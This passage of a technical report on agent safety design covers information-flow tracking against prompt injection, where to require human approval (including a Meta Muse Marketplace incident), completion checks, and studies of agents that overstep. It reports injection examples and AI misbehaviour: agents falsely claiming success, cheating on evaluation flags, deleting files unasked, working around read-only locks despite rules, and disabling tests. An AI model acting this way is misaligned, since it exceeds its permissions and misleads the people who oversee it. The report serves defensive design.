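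FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, uses two labels. The integrity label records whether data is trusted, and the confidentiality label lists who may read it. When the system combines several pieces of data, the result is untrusted if any piece was untrusted, and only people who may read every piece may read it.

Let E be the employee, F the finance manager, and S₁, S₂ and S₃ the suppliers. An email's permitted readers could be its sender and its recipients, so the first quote has the label {S₁, E}. The label of a comparison based on all three quotes is then

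{S₁, E} ∩ {S₂, E} ∩ {S₃, E} = {E}

The assistant can't send this comparison to the finance manager, who didn't receive the quotes. The company therefore needs a rule that the finance manager may read supplier quotes. With F added to each label, the result is

{S₁, E, F} ∩ {S₂, E, F} ∩ {S₃, E, F} = {E, F}

The comparison can now go to the finance manager but not to any supplier.

The integrity label protects the decision to send. FIDES can require that both the decision and the recipient come from trusted text, while allowing untrusted text to affect the body of the email. If a user asks for a summary of three emails, the process is as follows:

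1. The planner calls the tool that reads the emails, and FIDES stores the text in a variable that the planner can't see.
2. A quarantined model summarises the text, and FIDES stores the summary in a second variable.
3. The planner sends the second variable to the recipient in the user's request.

The planner chooses the recipient without seeing any of the emails, so no email can change that choice. An email can still spoil the summary, for example by instructing the quarantined model to return an empty one.

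Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, no attacks succeeded against either. These counts exclude cases the researchers judged harmless or wrongly scored, including attacks that only altered the text of a message, which the policies don't try to prevent.

FIDES also doesn't cover what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. If the assistant asked a supplier for a better offer only when a rival was cheaper, the request itself would reveal that a rival was cheaper.

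Later tests support the basic result. When *The LLMbda Calculus* reran CaMeL with its policies off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on a model called MiMo-v2.5. With the policies on, all attacks failed, but the agent completed far fewer legitimate tasks. The paper also compared the few remaining failures in four independent systems and found that they were much the same. One was a payment whose details came from a document the user had told the agent to follow. The paper concludes that these cases show a limit of information-flow tracking in general.

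A false statement can do damage even if the agent never follows a planted command. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) built 90 test cases in which an attacker tampers with the task in progress. In one, a platform's records authorise a refund of $899.99, but the buyer's evidence claims $1,074.99. An agent that believes the buyer uses the right tool for the right task but enters the wrong amount. Attacks of this kind succeeded 17.0% of the time without a defence and 15.4% with one that checked tool calls against a policy. Flow tracking can show that a figure came from the buyer, but a developer has to decide whether the buyer had any authority to set it.

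Zhang and colleagues therefore define an attack as content that tries to influence a decision its source has no authority to determine. This definition works well for the supplier comparison, where each supplier is the proper source for its own price but has no authority over a rival's. If a supplier misstates its own price, that is misinformation, and detecting it requires independent evidence.

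### The supplier comparison, redesigned

A safer version of the office assistant combines a fixed recipient, a reader without tools and a simple form of tracking:

1. The gateway finds the quotes and fetches one message per supplier, with a token that can read but not send. It keeps the text out of the planner's sight.
2. A quarantined model reads each quote in a new session with no tools, network access or memory. It returns the total price, the currency, the delivery date, and whether the price includes delivery ("yes", "no" or "not stated").
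3. Ordinary code checks that the price and the date appear in that supplier's message. It takes the supplier's name from the company's own records, matched to the sender's address. If a check fails, the row says "See original quote".
4. Ordinary code puts the three rows in a plain-text table, with no links, images or attachments.
5. A separate component sends the table to the finance manager, with a token that can send but not read. The address comes from the company directory, and the component refuses to send a second email.

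Both mail services support the two tokens, and Microsoft lets an app with only `Mail.Send` save a copy in the Sent Items folder. The gateway restricts sending to the single recipient.

Suppose the first supplier's quote contains a hidden instruction to send that supplier the other two quotes. The model that reads the instruction can't carry it out, because it hasn't seen the other quotes, has no tools, and can return only four short fields. If the quote falsely claims that a rival has raised its price, the rival's row doesn't change, because that row comes from the rival's own message. The first supplier can still lie about its own price, or list two totals and hope the model picks the lower one. Code that checks whether the number appears in the message will accept the price in both cases, so the finance manager should open the winning quote before placing an order.

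This design also omits anything that doesn't fit a field, such as a remark that the price assumes a two-year contract. The reader could return such remarks as free text for the employee, who would decide whether to pass them on.

### What separation costs

The main objection to all this is that an agent is useful because it can read something and act on it, so strict separation removes the benefit along with the risk. Costa and colleagues measured the cost on AgentDojo with no attacks under way:

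| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks | Tasks whose steps depend on the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

The first three columns of figures show the share of tasks completed. Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than an ordinary agent under the same checks. But a comparison with an agent that has no checks is more relevant to this objection. Averaged over the four types, that agent completed 84.3% of tasks and FIDES completed 50.0%, a loss of about 34 percentage points.

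Some of these failures were by design, because many banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to block. Others happened because GPT-4o confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. With o1, a stronger model, completion of travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%. Both models are now old, and the drop in completed tasks would probably be smaller with current ones.

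Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *SPIDES*, which applied information-flow tracking to agents that use a web browser. They built 28 linked websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks, and assumed that the attacker could choose the model's output whenever untrusted text reached the model. SPIDES blocked every attack and completed between 67.1% and 86.1% of the ordinary tasks, depending on which of five frontier models it used. A rival system that controls only the movement of data between websites let 53.2% to 73.2% of attacks succeed, partly because an agent can leak data without leaving a site, for instance by posting account details in a public comment.

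SPIDES relies on website operators to label which parts of their pages are untrusted or confidential. Zverev and colleagues could label their own 28 sites, but an agent on the open web would find few pages with these labels.

*The LLMbda Calculus* describes tests in which task completion fell sharply when CaMeL's policies were on, while a system called Randori had near-perfect security and completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. The loss in task completion varies a great deal with the design and the tasks, so a developer should measure it on the work the agent will do.

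One avoidable cause of lost work is label creep, in which data picks up restrictions from inputs that didn't affect it. If the assistant reads a confidential personnel email before it writes the comparison, a cautious system will restrict the comparison too, even if it contains nothing from the email. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs contributed to an output and drops the labels from the rest. It removed significantly more label creep than six of the seven methods it was compared with, and a policy that used its labels still blocked all 34 attack calls in the test.

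Some agents lose much of their value under strict separation. A research assistant that could visit only a short list of websites would miss most of what it was looking for. Meta would let such an agent browse freely but keep private data away from it. An agent that has to "deal with whatever is in my inbox" is harder to accommodate, because the messages determine what it should do next. Meta concedes that some popular uses will not fit its rule, including background work that a person can't usefully supervise.

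Many office jobs are easier because their steps don't depend on what the agent reads. This was true of 95% of the office tasks in AgentDojo, so a good enough planner could complete them without seeing any untrusted text. The supplier comparison also has fixed steps, since the assistant has to find three messages, extract the same four fields from each, and send one table to one person, whatever the prices are.

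## Choosing when the agent must ask a person

The redesigned office assistant can finish the supplier comparison without asking anyone, because the employee's request and the grant settle everything it has to do. In other work, some decisions come up only along the way, and the agent then needs an approval, which is a person's consent to a particular action or class of actions. If the developer requires too few approvals, the agent will make commitments its user never considered, but with too many, the user will stop reading the requests.

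### The Muse pickup

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's new personal agent, Muse, handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. He entered his address as the pickup location. According to SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*, Muse let him grant one-time or permanent permission to message buyers, and he chose "Allow Always".

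Muse accepted a low offer, gave the buyer the address and arranged a pickup for that evening. *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) gives the times from Muse's report to Robb. The buyer reached the building at about 9:15pm. At 9:27 he received an automatic reply, "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was out. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Robb says Muse didn't ask him about the sale until after the buyer had arrived.

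David Singleton, a Meta executive, first responded that in similar reports Muse turned out to have followed direct instructions and asked for permission correctly. Robb disputed this, but then reviewed the activity with Meta. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) reports that the "Allow Always" setting covered a reply template containing the address. Robb had expected Muse to ask again before it accepted an offer or arranged a visit. Singleton said Meta's review found "no breach of privacy controls", and Robb said Meta would make the permission prompt clearer. Meta did acknowledge a separate error, described in Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026), in which Muse suggested that Robb would take $100 less than his minimum price for another item.

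Meta's controls for its AI agent, Muse, were poorly designed, even if Meta is right that they worked as intended. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes a separate system, Sentinel, that allows each of Muse's actions, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval. Meta says Muse has separate checks for steps such as sending email and making purchases. But Sentinel treated a Marketplace message that closed a sale and disclosed a home address as an ordinary reply. The need for approval should have depended on the message's effect rather than its channel. In *Meta's Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller's home*, Arntz (2026) similarly warns that permission to reply may end up covering sensitive information and in-person meetings.

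### What happens when an agent asks every time

Muse could have asked Robb before every message, but users of coding agents that already work this way approve nearly everything. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of the company's coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%.

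Most of those prompts were probably for harmless commands, so the approval rate doesn't prove that people were careless. In a more informative controlled test, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

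The testers had no code of their own to lose, so developers working on their own systems may be more careful. The drop over a session may also partly reflect who was still being tested after 50 prompts, since people who click quickly get through more prompts. Even so, a safeguard that misses most clearly dangerous commands shouldn't be the main one.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject many plans because the code would be bad rather than dangerous, but they are at least reading them. This supports Huang's argument for approving outcomes before operations. Some software development tools already ask the user to approve an end state before the agent writes any code. In the supplier comparison, the employee could approve the table's layout and recipient once instead of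 approving five calls.

### A procedure for placing approvals

The developer can take each action the agent might attempt and ask four questions:

1. Does the grant cover it? An action outside the grant needs approval, however harmless it looks. If the task could never need the action, the gateway should refuse it without asking.
2. Can someone undo the effect completely, and soon enough? The assistant can delete a draft, but it can't make somebody forget an email.
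3. Does it reach anyone outside the organisation? The employee can ask a colleague to ignore a wrong figure. A supplier who has seen a rival's price can use it.
4. What could a mistake cost? This includes money, lost work and harm to people. The developer should set a limit, such as $100, and apply it to the task's total, or ten purchases of $90 will all go through.

An action within the grant needs approval if it is hard to undo and either reaches outside the organisation or could cost more than the limit. Anthropic's default block rules for Claude Code address similar concerns, including irreversible loss, data sent to services the user never specified, and changes to shared resources.

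The procedure gives these results for the office assistant:

| Action | In the grant? | Can it be undone? | Reaches outsiders? | Cost of a mistake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the quotes | Yes | Nothing to undo | No | Very low | Go ahead |
| Read three quotes | Yes | Nothing to undo | No | Low | Go ahead |
| Send the comparison to the finance manager | Yes | No | No | Low, because the finance manager checks the winning quote | Go ahead |
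| Open a fourth message | No | Nothing to undo | No | Low | Ask |
| Send a corrected comparison | No | No | No | Low | Ask |
| Schedule a check for a late quote | No | Yes | No | Low | Ask |
| Ask a supplier whether delivery is included | No | No | Yes | Moderate | Ask |
| Order from the cheapest supplier | No | Rarely | Yes | The price of the order | Refuse, and require a new task |
| Forward all incoming mail | No | Not for mail already sent | Yes | Very high | Refuse |

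A normal run therefore needs no approval beyond the employee's original request. If the harness required approval before each of the five calls, one comparison every working day would produce about 100 prompts a month, almost all for the same harmless steps.

Under the same test, Muse could have told buyers on its own that the keyboard was still available, but it needed to ask Robb before agreeing to a sale or giving a stranger his home address. Those actions are hard to undo, reach outside the household and could put someone in danger. According to NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap*, the buyer had said he would come between 8 and 10pm, so Muse had enough information to ask Robb, in one question, whether to accept the offer and share his address with this buyer for a pickup that evening.

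The harness or gateway has to enforce the approval requirement, because an agent can lose an instruction to wait. Huang describes a researcher at Meta who told an email agent to suggest messages to archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to. The agent's memory system dropped the instruction, and the agent began deleting messages.

### What the request for approval must show

Suppose the second supplier's quote doesn't state whether the price includes delivery, and the assistant proposes to ask. A prompt such as "Allow the assistant to send email?" gives the employee almost nothing to judge. A useful one shows the exact action, the recipient, the content and the duration:

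| Field | What the employee sees |
|---|---|
| Action | Send one email, without attachments |
| Recipient | The second supplier's sales address, from the company's records |
| Content | "Does the total in your quote include delivery?" |
| Duration | This email only. The request expires in 20 minutes |
| Reason for asking | The grant doesn't cover email to suppliers |

Ordinary software should fill in these fields from the call the gateway is holding. If the model writes the description, a mistake or a planted instruction can make the action look safer than it is. The gateway should then send exactly what the employee approved. If the employee doesn't answer in time, the gateway should treat that as a refusal.

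An operation's name may not make its effects clear. In one incident at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it chose a cloud role with full administrative control. A person who saw only the role's name might well have approved it, so the approval prompt should state what the role allows.

The prompt should also mark any detail the agent chose itself. A different Anthropic user asked an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

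### How "always allow" changes the decision

A person approving one email can see all these details, but choosing "always allow" usually means approving a type of action and leaving the recipient, content and duration open. Robb's single choice covered buyers who hadn't written yet and offers that hadn't been made.

People readily choose such options. For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 people in the US to train a simulated assistant and excluded two for invalid responses. In each of 20 permission questions, participants chose whether to share each piece of data always, this time, not this time or never. In five of the questions, the assistant also asked for data that the task didn't need, and every question included a warning that this could happen.

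In the study, 95.1% of participants chose "always share" at least once. For requests with only necessary data, 82.8% did so, compared with 74.4% for requests that included unnecessary data. Wu and colleagues suggest that the assistant's mistakes made some people more cautious. However, participants saw only a third as many requests with unnecessary data, so they had fewer chances to choose "always share" for them.

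Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission* reports that about 90% of participants shared unneeded data in at least some scenarios. According to the paper itself, 90% did so in at least 15.4% of the requests they faced, and only 3.0% never did. Participants shared unneeded data 78.2% of the time when they believed it was necessary, and about 38% of the time even when they had recognised it as unnecessary.

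The tasks were imaginary, and the study asked people to teach an assistant their preferences, which may have encouraged permanent answers. But participants distinguished between types of data. They chose "always share" for 55.6% of entertainment requests, 22.2% of financial requests and 27.7% of requests from a work email tool.

Claude Code users behave similarly with real commands. According to Anthropic, 62% of them have either clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer, or used a mode that skips the prompts. Some save a rule that lets the agent run any Python program, which in practice lets it run any command.

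Removing "always allow" would bring back the flood of prompts, so it is better to limit it. The employee could let the agent send the finance manager one comparison in the approved format each Friday until the end of the quarter. Muse's controls can already limit a permission to a task, transaction or period of time, according to Axios, so Meta could have offered Robb a narrower option, such as letting the agent answer questions about the keyboard without disclosing the address. The setting should also specify who can receive the messages because, as Arntz notes, "anyone who messages me" is a very different audience from "people I approve".

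### Letting software approve

Some companies now use a model to make these decisions. Claude Code's auto mode, the default for new sessions on several subscription plans since August 2026, works as follows:

1. Actions that only read or search go ahead, as do edits inside the project folder.
2. Other actions go to a classifier, a separate model that receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which could be persuasive but wrong, or the outside material the agent has read, which could contain planted instructions.
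3. The classifier first makes a quick decision and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, it examines the action again with more reasoning and may clear it.
4. The agent receives the reason for any block and looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decisions go back to the user.

In Anthropic's March evaluation, the quick check alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, and adding the second check reduced this to 0.4%. But the second check also raised the share of real oversteps that were missed from 6.6% to 17%, on a sample of only 52. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history. Muse's permission system made much the same error when it treated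 permission to reply as permission for a home visit.

In the August study, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands given to the 1,053 testers. It stopped 800 that the testers approved, while the testers stopped 6 that it would have allowed. Apollo Research, a safety company, then attacked the classifier with synthetic cases. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

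Anthropic also reports that none of 720 planted-instruction attacks succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the classifier helps, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded on average against the company's latest models without it.

Ambiguous requests are much harder to approve automatically. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test with 128 ambiguous requests about running software systems, in which auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked. Many of the missed actions were file edits that never reached the classifier. The test focused on difficult cases, so everyday miss rates should be much lower, but the results suggest that automated approval works best when the limits are already clear.

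Wu and colleagues instead used a model to predict each user's choices about sharing data. It was right 85.1% of the time, but it would have shared data in 15.2% of the cases where the user had chosen "never". Accuracy rose to 94.4% when the model answered only the requests it was confident about, which were about a quarter of the total. Its training data also included people's habit of sharing too much, so even a perfect predictor would repeat that habit.

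### Few approvals or many

An agent has good reasons to ask often. The user may have information that no classifier has, such as whether anyone is at home to hand over a keyboard. In Yan's study of people without software backgrounds, asking users to approve each action blocked more overreach than having them write rules in advance. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

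But few people keep up that level of care through dozens of prompts a day. Yan's result also favours individual approvals over rules that untrained users write, but it doesn't show that they are better than a grant that a developer has written and a colleague has reviewed. For routine office work, a reviewed grant with an occasional approval is the better design. A classifier can serve as an extra check on actions the grant allows, but a person should still decide on anything that is irreversible and goes to an outsider.

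Frequent requests for approval make more sense when a type of task is new and nobody has seen which steps it needs. After a few weeks, the developer can review the answers. If employees approve nearly every request to open a fourth message, either the limit of three is too low or they have stopped reading the prompts. The developer should check a sample of those messages to find out which, and raise the limit to four if opening them was justified.

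## Stopping when the task is done or cannot be done

Approvals apply only to actions, so they don't determine whether an agent has finished or should give up. Many harnesses leave both decisions to the model. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) lists more than a dozen agent frameworks, including ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in which a signal from the model helps determine whether the loop continues. In one of the paper's test runs, an agent had to raise a customer's connection speed to at least 200 Mbps. It measured 27.5 Mbps and declared the task done, and the harness ended the run.

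### Why an agent's "done" is weak evidence

Agents that fail often report success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) measures this in AppWorld, a set of simulated tasks in personal apps, where a database shows what changed. Among agents that explicitly signal completion, 75.8% of failures came with a claim of success. In *DeployBench* (2026), where agents install software from research papers, the agent ended 102 of the 181 failed runs and reported success in 60 of those. Many of the agents had run a check first, but on the wrong target or with a weaker test than the benchmark's.

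Those figures are shares of failures, so they don't measure how often agents wrongly report that a task is done in everyday use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real coding sessions by the research group Transluce, found severe overselling in 1.8% of the sessions that came from a public dataset. If office work had the same rate, an employee who asked an agent for one comparison every working day would get four or five badly misleading reports a year, with nothing to distinguish them from the accurate ones.

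Asking a second model to read the transcript is of limited help in checking whether a task is done. According to *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, model judges tend to treat a confident closing message as evidence of completion, and an agent that wrongly reports success also ends with such a message.

### A condition that software can test

A completion condition is a test, set before work starts, that decides whether the task is finished. "Compare the quotes properly" won't do, because no software can check it. The condition should rely on records that the agent can't write, such as the gateway's log or the mail service's response. For the supplier comparison, it could have five parts:

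| Requirement | Evidence | When to check |
|---|---|---|
| The table has one row for each of the three suppliers | The list of suppliers in the grant | Before sending |
| Each row comes from that supplier's quote | The message identifier, sender and date in the gateway's log | Before sending |
| The price and delivery date match the quote | Ordinary code finds both values in the message | Before sending |
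| No field is empty | Each field has a value, "not stated" or "See original quote" | Before sending |
| One email went to the finance manager | The mail service's response | After sending |

The first four checks come before the email, while the agent can still supply a missing row.

Checks like these matter more as the task gets longer. *StructAgent* (2026) describes an agent that had to fill in the host cities of 21 conferences in a spreadsheet but declared the job done after eight. A separate auditor rechecked the cells, rejected the claim and kept the task open until all 21 were filled in.

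Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, proposes a general method called evidence-carrying termination:

1. Before the run, trusted software writes a contract that lists the required answers, what each must cover and which calculations are allowed.
2. During the run, it records every tool result in a ledger, with its source, its scope and whether the call succeeded.
3. When the agent wants to finish, it submits a certificate, which gives each answer, the ledger entries behind it and the calculation.
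4. Ordinary code checks that no answer is missing and that the entries exist and cover the right subject and dates. It then repeats the calculation. If any check fails, the agent gets the reason and the run continues.

Liu compared this verifier with a controller modelled on an existing agent system. When the task was unfinished, the controller stopped too early in 40 of 66 runs and the verifier in none. The verifier also produced slightly more properly supported completions, 97 against 92 out of 132, so it wasn't avoiding early stops by refusing everything. A language model that read the whole record did worse than the verifier on both unfinished and finished tasks, ending 18 of 66 unfinished ones and keeping 21 of 66 finished ones open. The verifier added about 0.9 turns, 2.3 seconds and a quarter of a cent per run.

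The tasks were synthetic and Liu designed most of the faults to match known obligations, so the zero result is weak evidence about faults nobody thought of. The contract can also be wrong. If it doesn't specify euros, the verifier will accept a total in dollars. Still, the individual checks are worth copying. When Liu removed the check that repeats the calculation, the verifier accepted all 36 altered answers.

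### What may follow completion

Post-task continuation is any action an agent takes after the completion condition is met. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) uses a narrower definition that counts only activity after the agent has produced its final answer. This definition leaves out an assistant that sends the comparison at 9:12 and keeps reading mail without writing a final answer.

A final check, clean-up and a report are useful after the main work ends, and the harness can allow them if each has a limit. In the supplier comparison, the final check compares the copy in Sent Items with the approved table. Ordinary software handles the clean-up, including withdrawing credentials. The employee gets a report showing what was sent, to whom, and which fields the suppliers left open. The harness then ends the run, even if the model outputs another action.

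The agent's permission to send ends with the task, so if it finds a mistake in the final check, it includes the mistake in the report for the employee to deal with.

### How long agents continue after finishing

In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) measured how much work coding agents do after they have succeeded. The agents fixed real bugs from the SWE-bench family of benchmarks, and software outside the agent saved the code after each step. After each run, the researchers ran the benchmark's official tests on every distinct version to find the first correct one. The agents never saw these tests or their results, so the measurement couldn't influence when they stopped.

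If F is the first step at which the code passes and S is the step at which the agent stops, then

termination lag = S − F

share of the run after the fix = (S − F) / S

The study covered five models, two harnesses and three benchmarks. In its main settings, the median share of steps that came after the first correct fix in successful runs ranged from 35% to 60%. Qwen3-Coder was at the low end. On SWE-bench Verified, it typically had a correct fix at step 30 and stopped at step 48, while Laguna-XS.2 had one at step 38 and stopped at step 95. On the same benchmark, the share was 54% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 36% for GPT-6 Luna, both commercial models.

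Most of this extra work was checking. Running tests, writing new ones and building the project took 48% to 63% of the later steps, and further reading of the code took 15% to 29%. Agents seldom edited the source again, except for Seed-OSS on the hardest benchmark, where edits made up 19% of the later steps.

The edits sometimes broke a correct fix. In 61% to 96% of the runs that reached one, the fix stayed correct to the end. In most of the others, the agent broke the fix and then repaired it, but in 1% to 8% it broke the fix and submitted code that failed.

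### Why an agent may not know that it has finished

Cim and colleagues could identify the first correct fix because they had the official tests, but the agent had only its own evidence, so that 35% to 60% should not be counted as waste. Among runs that eventually produced a correct fix, the first edit was already correct in 82% of Qwen3-Coder's runs on SWE-bench Verified, but in only 38% of Seed-OSS's runs on the harder tasks. A harness that stopped Seed-OSS at its first edit would have lost most of its successes on those tasks.

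Newer models seem to have particular trouble recognizing when a task is finished. Wang and colleagues had agents in a simulated telecom support job label each reply with the stage the task had reached. GPT-5.5 was right at most 11.5% of the time midway through the task, but about 88% of the time once it was complete. GPT-6 Astra showed the opposite pattern. After the researchers removed some formatting that their software couldn't read, it was right every time midway but only 48.1% of the time at completion. All its errors at completion named an earlier stage, so a harness that relied on those labels would have continued working on finished tasks.

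Stopping too early can be just as harmful. *SkillHorizon* (2026) describes a document task in which a GPT agent submitted its final answer after completing 11 of 81 pages and using 172 of its 1,715 permitted tool attempts. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 78.6% of the benchmark's short tasks and 8.1% of the longest. When it failed the longest tasks, it typically stopped with 96.1% of its allowance left. The harness has a large effect on this. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 18.0% of 50 finance tasks in one configuration and 84.0% in another.

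An agent may also continue because it has to guess what counts as finished. In the security evaluation that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, the answer to each task was a string called a flag. According to OpenAI, most of the agents had already obtained the correct flag by cheating, but they had read that the published version of the evaluation also checked how a flag was found. Many therefore kept attacking Hugging Face for days after finding the answer. OpenAI's internal version didn't have that check, so the continued attacks didn't improve their scores.

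A developer should therefore tell the agent the completion condition and let it submit work for testing. An agent that knows the test may try to pass it without doing the task, as these agents did when they looked up their flags. That is a reason to keep the evidence out of the agent's reach and to enforce the grant separately. Hiding the condition wouldn't have helped here, since the agents guessed at it anyway.

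### An 80-step run with a ten-step allowance

Suppose a coding agent has 80 steps to fix a bug. The harness allots 70 to the work and reserves ten for wrapping up. The task counts as done when the project's tests and a new test for the reported bug all pass.

After each edit, the harness runs the tests. When they pass, it saves that version of the code and starts the allowance. During the allowance, the agent may read files and run tests on a scratch copy, but it may not change the saved version. The agent can reopen the task if it produces a test that the saved version fails. If the tests still haven't passed at step 70, the agent uses the last ten steps to write up what it has done.

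| What happens | With an 80-step limit only | With the closing allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Tests pass at step 30, and the agent would stop at step 46 | Ends at step 46 | Ends by step 40 |
| Tests pass at step 30, and the agent would never stop | Ends at step 80 | Ends by step 40 |
| Tests pass at step 30, and the agent would break the fix at step 38 | May end with broken code | Keeps the version from step 30 |
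| The tests miss a fault, and the agent finds it at step 36 | The agent fixes it | The task reopens with 34 working steps left |
| The tests miss a fault that the agent would find at step 45 | The agent fixes it | Ends at step 40 with the fault |
| Tests never pass | Ends at step 80, perhaps halfway through an edit | Ends at step 80 with a report |

The fifth row is the drawback of the allowance. How often it occurs depends on how good the tests are and how long the agent normally takes to check its work. Ten steps would be short for Qwen3-Coder on SWE-bench Verified, where the median lag was 16 steps and nine in ten successful runs ended within 22 steps of the fix. A developer who doesn't trust the tests could allow 22. The saved version is useful however long the allowance is, because it prevents the failures in which an agent ruins its own correct work.

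The office assistant needs much less, because its completion condition covers nearly everything software can check and its work is over once the email is sent. Two steps are enough, one to read back the sent copy and one to report. It also can't reopen the task, because it has used its only permission to send.

### Extras that nobody requested

A completion condition tests whether the agent did what the user asked, but not whether it did anything else. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and an old file with the only copy of the company's production passwords. Deleting the junk files completes the task, but three of the four products in the example also deleted the passwords.

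The Overeager-Bench benchmark has 500 scenarios, each with a harmless request that the agent can complete without overstepping. In about 7,500 runs with four products and six models, the average rate of overstepping was 10.8%.

A separate set of 76 scenarios came in two versions that differed only in whether they stated what the user had consented to. Claude Code running GLM-4.6 never overstepped when the statement was included, but overstepped in 17.1% of scenarios when it was left out. With two other models, leaving it out raised the rate from 3.9% to 15.8% for one and from 3.9% to 21.1% for the other.

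A sentence or two about scope is therefore well worth including in a prompt, but its usual effect is smaller than 17 points. Qu and colleagues chose those scenarios by hand. When they also varied the wording, the files and the distractions, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 points.

The choice of harness mattered more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, which by default asks before it continues. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks than the other three products, although its figures exclude runs that timed out.

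Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut off 100 real coding sessions partway through and had one model play the user while another continued as the agent. In one version, the user only asked questions, such as why a piece of code was slow. A model acting as judge found that Kimi K3 took unrequested action in 31 of 100 sessions and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15. DeepSeek answered one question about feasibility with "It's fully feasible — I've implemented it locally."

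These counts are probably too high. A person reviewed a sample and found that the judge's precision on this behaviour was only 0.55, so nearly half of the cases it flagged may have been false alarms. Across all three situations in the study, about seven in ten sessions received the lowest score for overeagerness.

The judge was more reliable in another situation, where the agent needed to edit a file that someone had made read-only. All three models tried to get around the lock in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions. The models may have mistaken the lock for a fault, so Lim and Neo added a written rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro then stopped trying to get around the lock, but Kimi K3 still tried in 13 sessions. One Kimi agent called the rule a "hard constraint" and then looked for ways around it.

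Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, surveyed 39 papers and found that none of those on access control dealt with harmless requests that lead to unauthorised actions. Narrow permissions prevent many of these actions. A question is complete once it is answered, so an agent asked a question should get read-only permission. If the agent identifies a change to make, it can propose it in the answer.

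### Agents that persist when they are stuck

Some tasks can't be finished by any permitted means. For *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built ImpasseBench to test what agents do in such cases. They took 102 solvable bug fixes and introduced one of twelve faults into each run, such as a full disk or a source folder that the agent can't write to. For the lasting faults, they defined in advance what an agent would have to observe to know what was wrong. This let them distinguish over-persistence, where the agent continues after it has enough evidence to ask for help, from premature handoff, where it gives up before it has that evidence or has tried a reasonable remedy.

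In one run, a Gemini 3.5 Flash agent was working with a locked source folder. By step 5, its edit had failed, it had checked who owned the folder, and it had tried and failed to change the permissions. It could have known then that only an administrator could help, but it kept retrying, tried to gain administrator access and disabled the failing test. It stopped only when it reached its 80-step limit.

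Across the eight models, agents commonly kept working after they had enough evidence to stop. For faults that required outside help, they had enough evidence in 98.6% of runs, after 7.5 steps on average. They then made another 38.9 tool calls on average, and 34.0% of runs continued until the harness cut them off. Every unsafe action the researchers detected in these runs, such as guessing passwords or reading protected credentials, came after the agent had enough evidence to stop.

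The agents already had an honest way out, since they could submit their work and mark it as unverified. Chen and colleagues then added a tool called `escalate_to_human`, with instructions to use it for lasting problems the agent couldn't fix. The results changed considerably:

| Faults that need outside help | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls after sufficient evidence | 38.9 | 17.5 |
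| Runs that hit the limit | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Runs with an unsafe request after sufficient evidence | 3.89% | 0.68% |

The study introduced the tool and the instructions together, so it can't separate their effects. The improvement depended on the model. Kimi K2.5 hit the limit 73 percentage points less often, while a small Qwen model used the tool in only 19.7% of these runs.

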